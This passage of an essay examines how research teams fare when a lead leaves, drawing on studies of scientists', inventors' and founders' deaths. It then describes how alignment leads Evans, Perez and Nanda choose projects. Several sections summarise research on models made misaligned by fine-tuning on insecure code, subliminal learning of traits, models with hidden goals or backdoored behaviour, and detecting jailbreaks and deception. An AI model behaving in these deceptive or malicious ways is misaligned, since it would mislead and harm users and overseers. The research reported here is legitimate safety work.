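After the death, the coauthors' weighted output fell by 8.2% relative to their matches. Excluding papers written with the star, it still fell by 5.3%, so the loss of joint papers doesn't explain the whole drop. The drop took three or four years to become clear, and output showed no sign of recovering. Grief would more likely cause an immediate dip that fades. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that coauthors needed time to use up the star's last ideas, and that some felt the loss only when they next applied for a grant.

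The loss is small for any one person. The coauthors had published 88 papers on average over about 24 years, so 8% is roughly one paper every three years. Across 47 coauthors, it adds up to the output of nearly four people. If the four researchers on a small team each lost 8%, they would together lose about a third of one person's output, and the team would also lose the lead's own work.

That figure is probably too low for such a team, because most of the coauthors barely depended on the star. At least half had written only one paper with the star, and on average the last joint paper was nine years old.

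### Were ideas lost, or management?

The next table compares groups of coauthors, using percentages calculated from the study's estimates. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the two groups had really lost the same amount.

| Groups compared | Fall in first group | Fall in second group | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter with topics closest to the star's; the rest | 17% | 6% | 5% |
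| Same institution as the star; elsewhere | 5% | 9% | 33% |
| Ten or more joint papers; one or two | 10% | 7% | 70% |
| Former trainees of the star; others | 3% | 8% | 42% |
| Star in the most cited quarter; other stars | 11% | 3% | 8% |

Azoulay and colleagues give 12.2% for the coauthors with the closest topics, but this appears to be their extra loss compared with the rest.

"Superstar Extinction" concludes that the coauthors of a star scientist who died lost a source of ideas. Coauthors lost more if they worked on problems similar to the star's or if the star was highly cited. If stars mainly helped their coauthors get money, losing one who had large grants or sat on government funding panels should have done more harm, but there was no detectable extra harm. The evidence for the role of ideas is still fairly thin, because five independent comparisons with no real differences would produce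 at least one result significant at the 5% level about 23% of the time.

Coauthors in the same building as the star didn't suffer more than the others, which suggests that the main loss wasn't day-to-day help. But Azoulay and colleagues warn that a university may give extra support to the coworkers of someone who has died, which could hide a local loss. Many coauthors also had their own grants and laboratories, and only about 12% worked at the star's institution. The study can therefore show that a leading researcher's ideas help people she doesn't manage, but not how much her own staff would miss her management.

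Researchers on a small team usually work on the lead's topics, so their output may fall by closer to 17% than 8%. Four researchers would then together lose about two-thirds of one person's output. The loss could be larger if, unlike the coauthors, they couldn't carry on with projects of their own.

### Inventors whose employer had a gap to fill

In *Filling the Gap*, Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2022) studied people who worked for companies. They identified 845 inventors in Germany who had died at 60 or younger while working full time, and matched each with a living inventor of similar age, patent record, technical field and employer size. They then followed everyone who had patented with either inventor in the previous ten years.

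Overall, the dead inventors' collaborators produced about 2% fewer patents over the next five years. Those who worked elsewhere produced about 5% fewer. Those at the same workplace had no measurable loss, and the true effect for them is probably between a 2.5% fall and a 3% rise.

Poege and colleagues attribute the difference to the employer's need to keep its projects going. It is hard to hire an outsider who knows a half-finished project, so the surviving collaborators become more valuable and can ask for more resources or better conditions. In the first year after the death, collaborators at the same workplace were promoted about 70% more often than their matches, and in the first six months they were about 40% less likely to leave. The extra promotions came where the dead inventor had held a senior post, and the people who stayed were mostly those who had shared many of the inventor's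 patents.

Nobody observed the negotiations. A company might have raised the project's budget without anyone asking, or a smaller team might have coordinated more easily, as Brooks's count of communication channels would predict. Poege and colleagues argue that neither possibility explains both the promotions and the lower departure rate.

Either way, the company had the money and authority to reorganise the work. A small safety organisation may have nobody with both, especially if the lead also raised its funds. The German result also mostly concerns the loss of a colleague rather than a boss, since only about 13% of the collaborators had lost an inventor who held a senior position.

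The result still helps test claims about tacit knowledge. Poege and colleagues describe a lost colleague's intuition as almost impossible for others to acquire. If they are right, people at the same workplace kept patenting at the usual rate without that intuition.

### When the founder of a young firm dies

A young company built around its founder is closer to a small safety organisation. Becker and Hvide (2015), in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, studied 205 Norwegian firms whose founder had initially owned more than half of the shares and later died. They compared each with a similar firm that had started in the same year and still had its founder.

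A founder's death reduced the firm's survival by about 25%. Sales fell sharply, and firms showed no sign of recovering even after four or five years. The losses were large even in firms with five to eight employees, so they didn't come only from one-person businesses that closed when their owner died. They were also larger in industries that spend more on research and development. Some heirs may have chosen to close healthy firms, but that probably doesn't explain all the closures, because bankruptcies also doubled and heirs seldom choose bankruptcy.

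*Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (Becker and Hvide, 2022) later extended the work to nearly 1,500 deaths, this time counting anyone who had owned at least 10% of a firm at the start, according to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*. Small startups suffered mainly by closing, while larger ones survived more often but lost about 60% of their sales on average. In data Becker and Hvide described in VoxEU's *Do entrepreneurs matter*, about three-quarters of the firms had four employees or fewer in their first year.

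Any sudden change of boss can disrupt a firm, so Becker and Hvide also looked at the deaths of chief executives who hadn't founded their firms. These did much less damage than the deaths of founders who were chief executives. The damage was also smaller when the founder had only invested money and didn't work at the firm. The firms therefore seem to have lost something the founder personally contributed.

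It is harder to say what the founders contributed. Becker and Hvide found that sales fell more than employment, and take this as a sign that founders had made their employees more productive. But a firm would also sell less if customers had come because they knew the founder. Similarly, a research team whose funder trusted the lead personally could lose its grant after her death, even if the remaining members were able to choose good projects.

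Even when the loss of a lead does great damage, other members of the team can also be hard to replace. Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2021) found in *Early Joiners and Startup Performance* that non-founders who join a startup in its first year also play a critical role in its performance. A team might suffer nearly as much from losing the researcher who built all its experimental code as from losing its lead.

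These losses aren't directly comparable in size because papers, patents and sales measure different things, but they are larger where the survivors had less to fall back on. Coauthors had their own projects and the German inventors had an employer that could promote a replacement, while a young firm's staff often had neither. The effect of a lead's death on a team could therefore be anything from losing a few percent of its output to shutting down, depending on whether someone else can raise money and start projects.

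### Outsiders who waited

Leading researchers also affect the work of people who aren't their collaborators. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examined what happened to the research areas of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active. About half died after a long illness, but the main results were similar for sudden deaths.

Azoulay and colleagues defined each research area narrowly. They took every paper the star published as last author, the usual position for the head of a laboratory, in the five years before death. For each one, an algorithm found papers with similar words and keywords, without using citations or shared authors. The working-paper version gives the example of a 1998 paper on how yeast forms spores by Ira Herskowitz, a biologist who died in 2003, which led to a group of 72 related papers. One comparison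 area came from a paper on hepatitis C that a living scientist of similar standing published in the same journal in 1998.

After a star researcher died, former collaborators published 20.7% fewer papers in the star's area, relative to the comparison areas, while everyone else published 8.6% more. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so the total didn't fall and may have risen slightly.

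The increase in papers by non-collaborators was largest among those that later became highly cited, while the number of less cited papers fell slightly, if at all. Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little in the area before. They took up its central questions but drew on more recent work from other areas and mostly didn't cite the star.

The benefit to science as a whole is less clear. The newcomers' total output didn't rise, so their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere, and nobody knows how good that work would have been. The working paper also suggests that stars probably don't do science more harm than good, but that they tend to keep their dominant position "a bit too long".

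### Why the outsiders stayed away

In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on government funding panels and only three edited journals. So stars keeping rivals out by rejecting their grant applications or papers can't explain much of the result.

Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging an eminent researcher was enough to put outsiders off. Newcomers arrived mainly in areas that had lost an especially productive, well-funded or highly cited star. However, the same pattern could appear if outsiders stayed away because they expected the star's laboratory to get the good results first, even if they had no criticisms they were afraid to publish.

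The star's allies may also have affected how many newcomers entered the area. Among areas that had lost the most eminent stars, fewer newcomers arrived where the star's former collaborators had sat on funding panels, written many editorials or received much of the area's funding. Fewer also arrived where researchers shared a narrow set of ideas or mostly worked with each other. Some of these differences could be due to chance. They are also only correlations, because stars weren't randomly assigned to areas, even though the timing of their deaths may be close to random.

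### Unchallenged ideas inside one team

The study doesn't test whether a lead's own researchers also hold back their ideas and so leave her blind spots uncorrected. Most of the people who became more active after a death had never worked in the area, whereas a lead's researchers see her every week. Team members have more chances to object than an outsider does, but also more to lose if she takes it badly.

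The former collaborators are more like a team's members, and there is no sign that they had been holding back ideas. If the star had been suppressing their ideas, they should have published more in the area after the death, but they published a fifth less. They may have agreed with the star, had no better ideas, or taken their ideas to another topic. Some probably did change topics, since the fall within the area is much larger than the 8% fall in total output in the study of 112 deaths, although the two studies used different samples and measures.

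A team that wants to correct its lead's blind spots may therefore need someone who hasn't spent years working with her. Promoting her closest colleague would keep the projects running but might leave the same assumptions in place. A prominent lead also can't take other groups' silence as agreement, because if outsiders avoid her area while she is active, the people most likely to see a flaw in her approach may be working on something else.

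### Sudden deaths and planned handovers

A lead who leaves an alignment team for another job can train a successor, introduce them to funders and answer questions for months. Her departure should then do less damage than a sudden death, though she could add to the damage by hiring away the team's best researchers.

A planned change of leader can even help. Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, estimated that replacing founders improved the performance of startups backed by venture capital. Startups that replaced a founder did worse than those that didn't, but investors are more likely to replace founders when a firm is already struggling. To account for this, Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 American states' laws on whether employees may join a competitor, which altered how many outside executives were available.

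This is compatible with the Norwegian results. An investor can choose when to replace a founder and whom to hire, while a firm whose founder dies can choose neither. The investors could also recruit from many experienced executives. A safety team that needs someone with their own research agenda will have far fewer candidates, so it may not gain from a replacement in the same way.

The scientists who died were also unusually eminent. When the star was less cited, coauthors' output fell by only about 3%, which could be chance, so the loss of a lead with a short publication record might affect other people's work less. Her own team might still depend on her more than any coauthor depended on a star. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin advise against applying their results to fields that organise research differently, and note that the life sciences seldom have very small teams.

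If the lead takes a month away and leaves the decisions to the rest of the team, the team will find out which ones it can't make without the lead. A month is too short to show whether the team would run out of good projects. In the study of 112 deaths, that took years to show.

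## How single leads direct alignment teams in practice

Two AI alignment leads, Owain Evans and Ethan Perez, have described in interviews the decisions they make, which studies of leading researchers' unexpected deaths can't show. Evans directs Truthful AI, a small Berkeley non-profit that studies language models' behavior and self-knowledge. Perez, whose advice to junior researchers appeared earlier, works at Anthropic. Interviewers choose groups known for success, so nobody knows how many others have worked the same way and failed.

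The interviewers also knew the leads well, and they asked well-informed questions but were not sceptics. In June 2025 Evans spoke to Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, whom Evans's website lists among the people he mentored in 2016. Perez explained his method in *How I select alignment research projects* (2024) to Henry Sleight, then one of his fellows, and Mikita Balesni, whom Evans had mentored the year before.

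### Where Evans gets his ideas

Evans described his habits in Trazzi's *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2024), when his group was new. He sets aside time to think about how language models work, mostly alone with a pen and paper or a whiteboard, without running experiments or reading. He also gets ideas from talking with people outside the project. Since 2020, he has spent a lot of time trying prompts on models himself.

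He looks for concepts that people discuss but can't yet measure. One is situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in. He tries to define the concept well enough to test it, and says his training in philosophy and cognitive science helps.

Evans's account of where the ideas came from doesn't entirely fit the popular picture of a lead whose taste sets the direction. When Trazzi asked him about it, he began by crediting his collaborators. He said Rudolf Laine led one of the two projects they were discussing, and Johannes Treutlein and Dami Choi led the other. He also credited one of the stranger tests in Laine's project to somebody who isn't among its authors.

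Evans explains who came up with ideas more clearly than who chose which ones to pursue. As in the opening example, much of that choosing probably happens during recruitment, when researchers apply to work with him through MATS or the Astra Fellowship, which funds them for six months.

He sometimes asks outsiders to check his judgement. Before his group published a 2023 paper on a gap in how models learn facts, he asked someone at a leading AI company whether it would speed up the development of more capable models. He told Trazzi that he wanted an outsider's view to reduce bias. This was a sensible way to guard against a blind spot, though the group had already done the work.

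### An accident with insecure code

In 2024 Evans's group was testing whether models can describe habits they picked up from fine-tuning, a short extra round of training. The researchers had already trained models to take risks and wanted another example. Evans told Filan that he suggested a dataset, taken from an older Anthropic paper, of an AI assistant writing code with security flaws and not mentioning them. Models trained on it could report that they wrote insecure code. They also gave themselves low scores when the researchers asked how well aligned they were.

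Jan Betley, the project's first author, wondered whether these models were misaligned more broadly. He asked them questions unrelated to code, such as which historical figures they would invite to dinner, and they sometimes named leading Nazis. The group called this emergent misalignment because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour had made the models malicious in general.

Evans was sceptical at first. He thought the fine-tuning might have broken the models, so that some of their random answers happened to be nasty. The researchers trained other models for comparison. One of these, trained on nearly the same requests but with secure code, behaved almost normally. Evans credits Betley with noticing the effect first and says the group found it partly by accident, without a theory that led them to look for it.

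Evans proposed the dataset and Betley made the discovery. Asking a trained model a few more questions takes almost no effort, and Evans doesn't mention anyone having to approve them. At that point the group worked like Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, in which any member can start a project alone. If Betley had needed permission, he would have had to persuade a lead who still had doubts after seeing the answers.

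A panel might have turned Evans down too. Before releasing the results, the group asked AI and safety researchers what they expected, and none of this polling predicted the effect. In an earlier poll by Evans, alignment researchers wrongly expected most of the experiments in Treutlein and Choi's paper to fail.

Evans's taste probably mattered more after the team saw the model's answers. He told Filan that he had wanted for years to produce an example of misalignment that researchers hadn't deliberately trained into a model. A lead with other interests might have dismissed the model as broken and returned to the original project.

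Even this recent account is approximate. The paper on self-description had reported another odd result, which its authors thought might mean the insecure-code model was lying. Filan asked whether the group had noticed this before or after it suspected broad misalignment, and Evans wasn't sure. He said nobody knew of the effect before November 2024, so he was recalling events from at most a few months earlier.

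### From "evil numbers" to subliminal learning

The emergent misalignment paper included a less prominent experiment with what Evans calls evil numbers. The researchers trained models to write sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. This also produced some misalignment, but only when the questions and answers resembled the training data. Evans told Filan that the group hadn't explored this much and was now looking at it further.

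A paper on subliminal learning followed in July 2025. The researchers found that a model can pick up a preference, such as a liking for owls, by training on number sequences written by another model that has the preference. The effect occurs mainly when both models come from the same original model. Scientific American reports that in one version of the experiment, the first model was misaligned and the researchers removed numbers such as 666 and 911 from its output. The earlier experiment is therefore a plausible starting point for this one.

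It's less clear who had the idea. Evans explains the experiment at length in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* (2026) but doesn't say. The first two authors are Alex Cloud and Minh Le, and Evans is the last of eight. He lists both as people he mentored in 2025, so he may have proposed the work for them to carry out, but they could just as well have proposed it themselves.

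Cloud and Le also had ties to Anthropic. Scientific American describes Cloud as an Anthropic research fellow, and *Inside the Viral Subliminal Learning AI Paper with author Minh Le* traces Le's path from independent research through the company's fellowship to a job there. Only three of the subliminal learning paper's eight authors had worked on the emergent misalignment paper: Evans, Betley and Anna Sztyber-Betley. Subliminal learning is therefore hard to count as a product of one lead's taste at Truthful AI.

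The group made some of its later findings by accident and others by asking deliberate questions. Evans told 80,000 Hours that he and his colleagues were trying to understand some odd findings when they discovered that training a model on outdated bird names could make it act as if it lived in the 19th century. In another experiment, they tested whether harmless training data could also produce misalignment by training a model on 90 innocuous facts that together matched Hitler's biography, and it took on his views. The group could not have planned that experiment as a follow-up before Betley asked his questions, so that earlier accident changed what they looked for.

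### Fellows, permanent staff and speed

Evans's website listed nine papers for 2025 by about September of that year. He is the last author on at least seven, as supervisors usually are. Those seven have five different first authors. Betley and James Chua, both former mentees who now work at Truthful AI, account for four of the seven papers.

Most of the other researchers move on. Evans lists 13 people he began mentoring in 2024 or 2025. By about September 2025, two of them worked at Truthful AI, three were still MATS scholars, and eight had gone elsewhere, including three to Anthropic. With that much turnover, a group that chose its direction together would have to agree on it again with every new set of fellows. A lead who stays avoids this, which is a better reason to have one person set the direction than the meeting time it would save five long-standing colleagues.

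But Betley and Chua, like Evans, have stayed. Each worked on five of the nine papers, and six of the papers involved at least one of them. They probably carry much of the group's know-how from one project to the next, and could pass it to new fellows if Evans were away.

Evans's group worked quickly. By August 2025, nine months after emergent misalignment was first noticed, Evans and his coauthors had written the original paper on it, two papers extending that work to other kinds of models and training data, and a paper on subliminal learning. No similar group without a lead is available for comparison, and there is no count of the projects Evans's group abandoned.

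The reasons Evans gives for the group's speed have little to do with who makes the decisions. He told Trazzi that OpenAI's paid online service makes it cheap and convenient to fine-tune strong models, so researchers can try many things, although he guessed in his conversation with Filan that the experiments for one 2024 paper had cost about $50,000. He also mentioned his long experience with the models. He didn't say that the group saves time because nobody has to negotiate, but a lead may be less likely than others to notice the absence of arguments.

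Evans's taste shapes his group's choice of projects, but so does its limited access to technology as an outside organisation. He told 80,000 Hours that his team finds it harder to study whether narrow good behaviour can spread in the same way as bad behaviour, because they lack the tools that the leading companies use to train their models.

### Perez's criteria in 2024

In his 2024 interview, Perez said he could start a project from a problem and look for an approach, or try something promising and work out later which problem it helped with. He once woke up with an idea for testing whether a model knows it is being trained or tested. He tried some questions on models straight away, without first deciding how important the topic was, and the answers gave him something concrete to discuss.

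After about a day of experiments, he would write up the results and why they might matter. He sent the document to people inside and outside Anthropic and used their comments to help decide whether to continue. For a more developed idea, he wrote a two-page plan covering the problem, a possible solution and the experiments. The most useful comment at that stage, he said, was often that the project wouldn't matter much even if it succeeded completely. He had learned a lot from such comments from people at Redwood Research, another safety organisation.

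He also had some rules of thumb.

| Situation | What Perez advised in 2024 |
|---|---|
| One round of experiments takes more than a day | Treat it as a warning, and look for a simpler experiment |
| The first result needs a month of preparation | Usually avoid it, unless the idea is exceptionally good |
| The topic is new to the team | Read for about a day to see whether earlier work is relevant |
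| Another group has a similar plan | Talk for half an hour, then join them or leave it to them if the problem really is the same |
| The project is moving, but slowly | Compare it with the best alternative project |
| A clearly better AI model comes out | Try it at once, because there will be easy results that nobody has looked for |

Perez said that he didn't have particularly strong intuitions about alignment, held weaker opinions than others about which areas mattered, and relied on knowing what his colleagues found important. This fits poorly with the popular explanation of small teams' speed, because he works very fast but, by his own account, takes much of his sense of direction from other people.

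Quick tests can make up for some of the missing judgement. In the earlier example, 30% of candidate ideas were good, and a lead who was right 75% of the time reached a hit rate of 56%. A one-day test that is right 75% of the time would give anyone the same hit rate, with two and a half days of testing for each project started. If the lead screens the ideas first, and her mistakes are independent of the test's, the hit rate rises to 79% and testing takes about two days per project. But a day of experiments rarely shows that a method matters, so Perez still needed the comments.

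### Several projects at once

At the time of the interview, Perez's team at Anthropic was working on adversarial robustness, making models hard to trick into harmful behaviour. He also collaborated with outside researchers through MATS and the Astra Fellowship. His choice of robustness was not purely personal, since he made it partly because he expected jailbreaks to become dangerous soon and because AI companies had started to plan which safety problems they must solve before building more capable models. The team was open to several methods, such as training the model differently or monitoring it in use, and used early results to choose between them.

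Perez advised junior researchers against splitting their time as he did. He estimated that a new researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project achieves almost nothing beyond keeping up with it, while one who spends 30 hours gets about 10 useful hours. By that estimate, a new researcher working 60 hours a week gets at least 40 useful hours from one project but only 20 from two.

This helps explain why the decision to stop a project often falls to the lead. Perez found it easier to drop a slow project when he had a better one in mind, and in a team that follows his advice, the lead may be the only person working on more than one. The researchers can partly correct for this by asking other people about their projects, or by writing a two-page plan for an alternative, as Perez suggested. They could then argue for stopping without waiting for the lead to notice.

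Most of these remarks concern how Perez chose his own projects. He could hardly have supervised several other projects if researchers had not worked independently between meetings, as he expected them to. All of his advice here dates from 2024, when he said that the software that researchers needed changed about every six months.

### Whose ideas changed the plans

Perez's best example of a fast decision was his own. He was paying a data company to write questions that test models for undesirable traits, such as a desire for power, and each round took about a week. One Friday he told his collaborators that he would have a language model write the questions instead. By the end of the weekend he had hundreds, and he dropped his other project to continue this work. He didn't need anyone's agreement first, but the results were so clear that a group that decides everything together might have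 agreed by Monday.

In another case the idea came from a colleague. During an internship at DeepMind, Perez was searching large text collections for questions that people can't easily answer. The colleague asked whether he had tried generating them with a language model, and sent him some examples right after the meeting. The project changed direction that week and eventually became a paper on using one language model to find another's failures.

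Perez also recognised that quick experiments don't suit every decision. For a paper on models with hidden bad behaviour, the researchers first had to decide what kind of model was worth building. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers, spent a week thinking about it, and Perez said this was partly how they arrived at their design. Evans later took the insecure code from this paper.

In the interviews, Evans and Perez traced five turning points to particular people. Evans suggested the insecure-code dataset and Perez thought of generating the test questions, while Betley, the colleague at DeepMind and Hubinger supplied the other three ideas. Five anecdotes are too few to show how often such ideas come from leads. Perez was also an intern at DeepMind, not the lead, and successful people may credit others out of politeness. Still, the examples are evidence that a team's direction doesn't come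 only from its lead. Both men also quickly abandoned a plan when somebody else had a better one, and a team whose lead was more attached to her own ideas could change course more slowly.

The interviews contain less about open disagreement. Perez mentioned people who had worked with him, disagreed with his way of doing research and gone on to follow their own interests. He thought the experience had helped them form their own views. A fellow on a contract of a few months can leave fairly easily, which avoids an argument, but the lead loses the person most likely to point out a blind spot.

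### Speed on other people's agendas

One reader who commented on Perez's interview thought his method would lead to mediocre projects. The reader described it as starting from whatever is quick and easy while paying attention to what other people talk about. Such projects would reliably lead to publications, the reader argued, but somebody else would probably have done something similar anyway. By this account, Perez would work at high speed but produce little of lasting value.

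Perez replied that people who didn't like his research shouldn't follow his advice on choosing projects. He believed that alignment already had some promising agendas that too few people were working on, and that a fast team could double the amount of good work on one of them. He agreed that his approach would be wrong if the existing agendas were poor or already got more attention than they deserved. He suspected that the disagreement was partly about whether the field had a greater shortage of ideas or of people to carry them out.

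His own experience supports both sides. When he compared plans with other groups, he almost always found that they were working on somewhat different problems, so they were less likely to have produced his results. But he also advises looking for easy results whenever a better model comes out, and any competent group can do that the same day.

Betley found emergent misalignment the way Perez recommends, by trying a quick test and following up a strange answer. Evans told Filan that other researchers could presumably have found the effect earlier, perhaps even with the original GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. If he is right, an easy result went unnoticed for more than a year even though many people in the field were looking for one. A single famous success can't show that quick tests usually lead to work nobody else would have done, but the reader's objection doesn't hold for every project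 that starts with such a test.

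## Alignment teams that lost their lead or changed course

Evans and Perez were still running the groups they described, so their interviews can't show what happens when a lead leaves or backs the wrong idea for a long time. Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind lost its previous lead soon after he joined, and it spent much of 2024 on a technique that he now thinks received too much attention.

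### A successor who had joined as a researcher

Nanda had joined DeepMind to do his own research and took over the team with no management experience, according to Rob Wiblin's introduction to their interview. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he hadn't known whether he would be good at managing but thought it had gone reasonably well. In July 2025 he was managing about eight people. A year later, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) still named him as the team's lead.

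The team's parent group, which works on the safety of future AI systems, has published summaries of its research. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) covers the first two rows of the table, and the later summary covers most of the third. Sparse autoencoders are a method for splitting a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret.

| Period | What the team published |
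|---|---|
| Before sparse autoencoders | A study of how a large model answers multiple-choice questions; a search for how models store facts; a faster way to find which parts of a model matter for a behaviour; Tracr, a tool that builds models with known inner workings |
| 2024 | Two new designs for sparse autoencoders; Gemma Scope, a free collection of them for two of Google's open models |
| 2025 to mid-2026 | Negative results on sparse autoencoders; cheap detectors of misuse for Gemini, Google's main AI model; investigations of suspicious model behaviour; Gemma Scope 2 |

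The rows mark changes of topic and don't give the date of the handover. The new lead may not have caused the switch to sparse autoencoders, since researchers elsewhere took them up at the same time. The team clearly kept working after the handover, although a list like this wouldn't show a quiet few months. Nobody knows what the team would have published under the earlier lead.

The team had a lot of help when its lead left. A possible successor was already on the team, and a company paid the salaries, so no grant depended on a funder's trust in the person who left. The parent group grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in part of 2024, which nearly doubled its size. It also treated interpretability as one of its three main bets, so people outside the team shared its purpose. Shah, who manages Nanda, and Farquhar co-wrote the 2024 and 2026 summaries, so some of the senior people who knew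 the team's plans stayed.

This is more like the case of the German inventors, where colleagues at the same workplace had no measurable loss after a death, than that of the life scientists, where coauthors' output fell by about 8%. But the DeepMind lead stepped down rather than dying, so there may have been time to hand over the work. A team that closes after losing its lead is also unlikely to be the subject of a three-hour interview about its success.

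A small independent lab would have to create most of these conditions itself. It could let a second researcher choose and supervise a project each year, and introduce that person to its funders before anyone plans to leave. An outside adviser who hears regularly about the lab's plans could do some of what a manager above the lead does. The lead could also write down why she started or dropped each project, which would help a successor more than a list of papers. Even then, the lab would need some luck, as Nanda's team did when he joined only months before it needed a new lead.

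### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model processes a word, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers have found that concepts often correspond to directions, which are patterns in these numbers that grow stronger when the concept is relevant. For example, a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge should be strong in text about the bridge and weak almost everywhere else.

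A sparse autoencoder looks for such directions without anyone telling it which concepts to find. Let *x* be a list of activations. The autoencoder learns a set of directions *d*₁, …, *d*ₘ and gives each a strength *f*₁, …, *f*ₘ, which is zero or positive. Leaving out a constant, it tries to rebuild the activations as

*x̂* = *f*₁*d*₁ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ.

In a common version, training reduces the quantity

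‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + … + *f*ₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the use of many directions at once, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. An autoencoder with 100,000 directions might use only a few dozen on any one word. A researcher could then try to work out what each direction means by reading the text that activates it.

In late 2023, a group at Anthropic and another in the MATS programme published studies of the method on language models. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic's study had surprised him even though its model was tiny. The model had three directions for Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and numbers, and he wouldn't have thought to look for any of them. If the method worked on large models, researchers might be able to read most of what a model was computing, including any plan to deceive them.

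The formula doesn't measure whether a person can understand the directions. It uses sparsity as a proxy, but sparser directions aren't always easier to understand. For example, a model might represent both "this word starts with E" and "this word is elephant". Both directions should be active on the word "elephant", but the autoencoder can reduce its penalty by using only the second, which already implies that the word starts with E. The first direction then comes to mean "starts with E, unless the word is elephant", which is a worse concept even though the score has improved. Researchers call this feature absorption, and later designs have reduced it.

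### Half a year of improving the wrong number

In early 2024 Nanda's team judged its autoencoders mainly by how accurately they rebuilt a model's activations at a given level of sparsity. The team's two new designs did substantially better on this measure. In its blinded studies, raters who didn't know which design had produced a direction found the new directions just as easy to interpret as the old ones. The work was careful, but it couldn't show whether the method was useful.

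In his interview, Nanda gave the example of researchers replacing a model's activations with the rebuilt version and finding that the model keeps 90% of its performance. Nobody knew whether 90% was enough to catch a deceptive model, whether catching one required 99%, or whether how much performance the model kept was closely related to catching deception at all. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

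Unlike most leads choosing a problem, Nanda had plenty of quick feedback, but it was about a less important question. Researchers who see a number improve every few weeks have little reason to suspect that the project is not making useful progress, and their results may reassure the lead too. A team of eight that loses half a year this way loses four person-years of work.

The method was also expensive. Gemma Scope took about 20 petabytes of storage and roughly as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Some of that spending helped outside researchers, who could test the free autoencoders without paying to train their own.

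### The test that sparse autoencoders lost

The team made progress once it asked what it could do with the technique. In one test, it tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks unlike those in the training data. The researchers expected a detector built from an autoencoder's directions to handle new jailbreaks well, because it would rely on meaningful concepts rather than accidental features of the training examples.

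The team compared the autoencoder with a linear probe, one of the simplest available methods. To build a probe, researchers label prompts as harmful or harmless and find the weighted sum of the activations that best separates the two groups. The probe did much better, even on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Nanda attributes this to the autoencoder having found several concepts related to harm but not the one the team needed, which the labelled examples identified directly. Autoencoders also did poorly at removing knowledge from a model.

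Sparse autoencoders did well when researchers didn't know what to look for. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, and autoencoders helped other researchers discover it. In another study, researchers used autoencoders to find possible reasons why some newspaper headlines attract more clicks, with better results and less compute than existing methods. Nanda therefore still considers them useful, though not the breakthrough he had hoped for.

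The harmful-prompt test is weaker evidence about deception, which worries safety researchers more. A probe needs correctly labelled examples, and a model that states a falsehood may be lying or mistaken. Nanda said that perhaps 30% of the examples in a set meant to show deception would be honest errors, and that autoencoders might help researchers notice these errors. The team had good reason to work less on autoencoders but not to abandon them, and it later released more of them in Gemma Scope 2.

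### How long the reversal took

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Anthropic and MATS groups publish their studies |
| First half of 2024 | Nanda's team improves the method but learns little about its usefulness |
| Mid-2024 | Nanda starts to doubt the field's more ambitious aims, according to MATS |
| March 2025 | The team publishes its negative results and says it is giving the method lower priority |
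| December 2025 | The team announces its turn to what it calls pragmatic interpretability |

About a year and a half passed between the first studies and the negative results, long enough for five consecutive thirteen-week projects. Nanda's first doubts came around nine months before the results. The team may have moved people to other work well before it published, so it probably took less than nine months to act on those doubts.

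The December announcement went much further than dropping one method. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team describes moving away from reverse-engineering whole models and towards problems that matter directly for the safety of advanced AI. It now measures its progress on proxy tasks, tests that researchers can run on today's models and that should track a more distant goal. A proxy task for detecting deception might be to find a goal that other researchers have trained a model to conceal.

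### Who had raised the problem earlier

The team had critics. In its acknowledgements, it thanks Shah for many long discussions and for being right about many of its points "well before we were". It also credits several people outside DeepMind with making similar points first, including Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and the academic Jacob Steinhardt.

So the lead's manager had seen at least part of the problem. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the safety team has a lot of freedom to decide what to work on. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, his superiors had formal authority over the team's direction, while he had much of the real authority. This freedom lets a team pursue ideas its managers doubt, but it also means a mistake can last until the team itself discovers it.

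It isn't clear what Shah had been right about. He may have argued for testing research on useful tasks without expecting sparse autoencoders to fail the tests. He also co-wrote the 2024 summary, which described the sparse autoencoder work enthusiastically and presented Gemma Scope as a help to researchers everywhere. If Shah did have doubts about the method, they weren't strong enough to stop the project.

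One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of open problems in AI safety. The commenter thanked Nanda for changing course openly when most people do it quietly, but thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable. They blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah, one of the field's most influential researchers.

The 2021 list shows that the commenter wasn't relying on hindsight. However, someone who doubts an entire field will be right whenever one of its methods disappoints, and the team couldn't have used such general doubt to decide which methods to keep. Linear probes, which also use a model's internal activity, did better than Nanda had expected any technique to do.

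If the commenter is right about the culture, the field was more responsible for the mistake than the lead was. Nanda says sparse autoencoders were a craze for most of 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI trained larger ones than his team did. If interpretability researchers had voted in early 2024, they might well have chosen the same project. The team would have gained more from a sceptic who worked on something else and could insist on a test of usefulness within the first month or two.

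### What the lead's position changed

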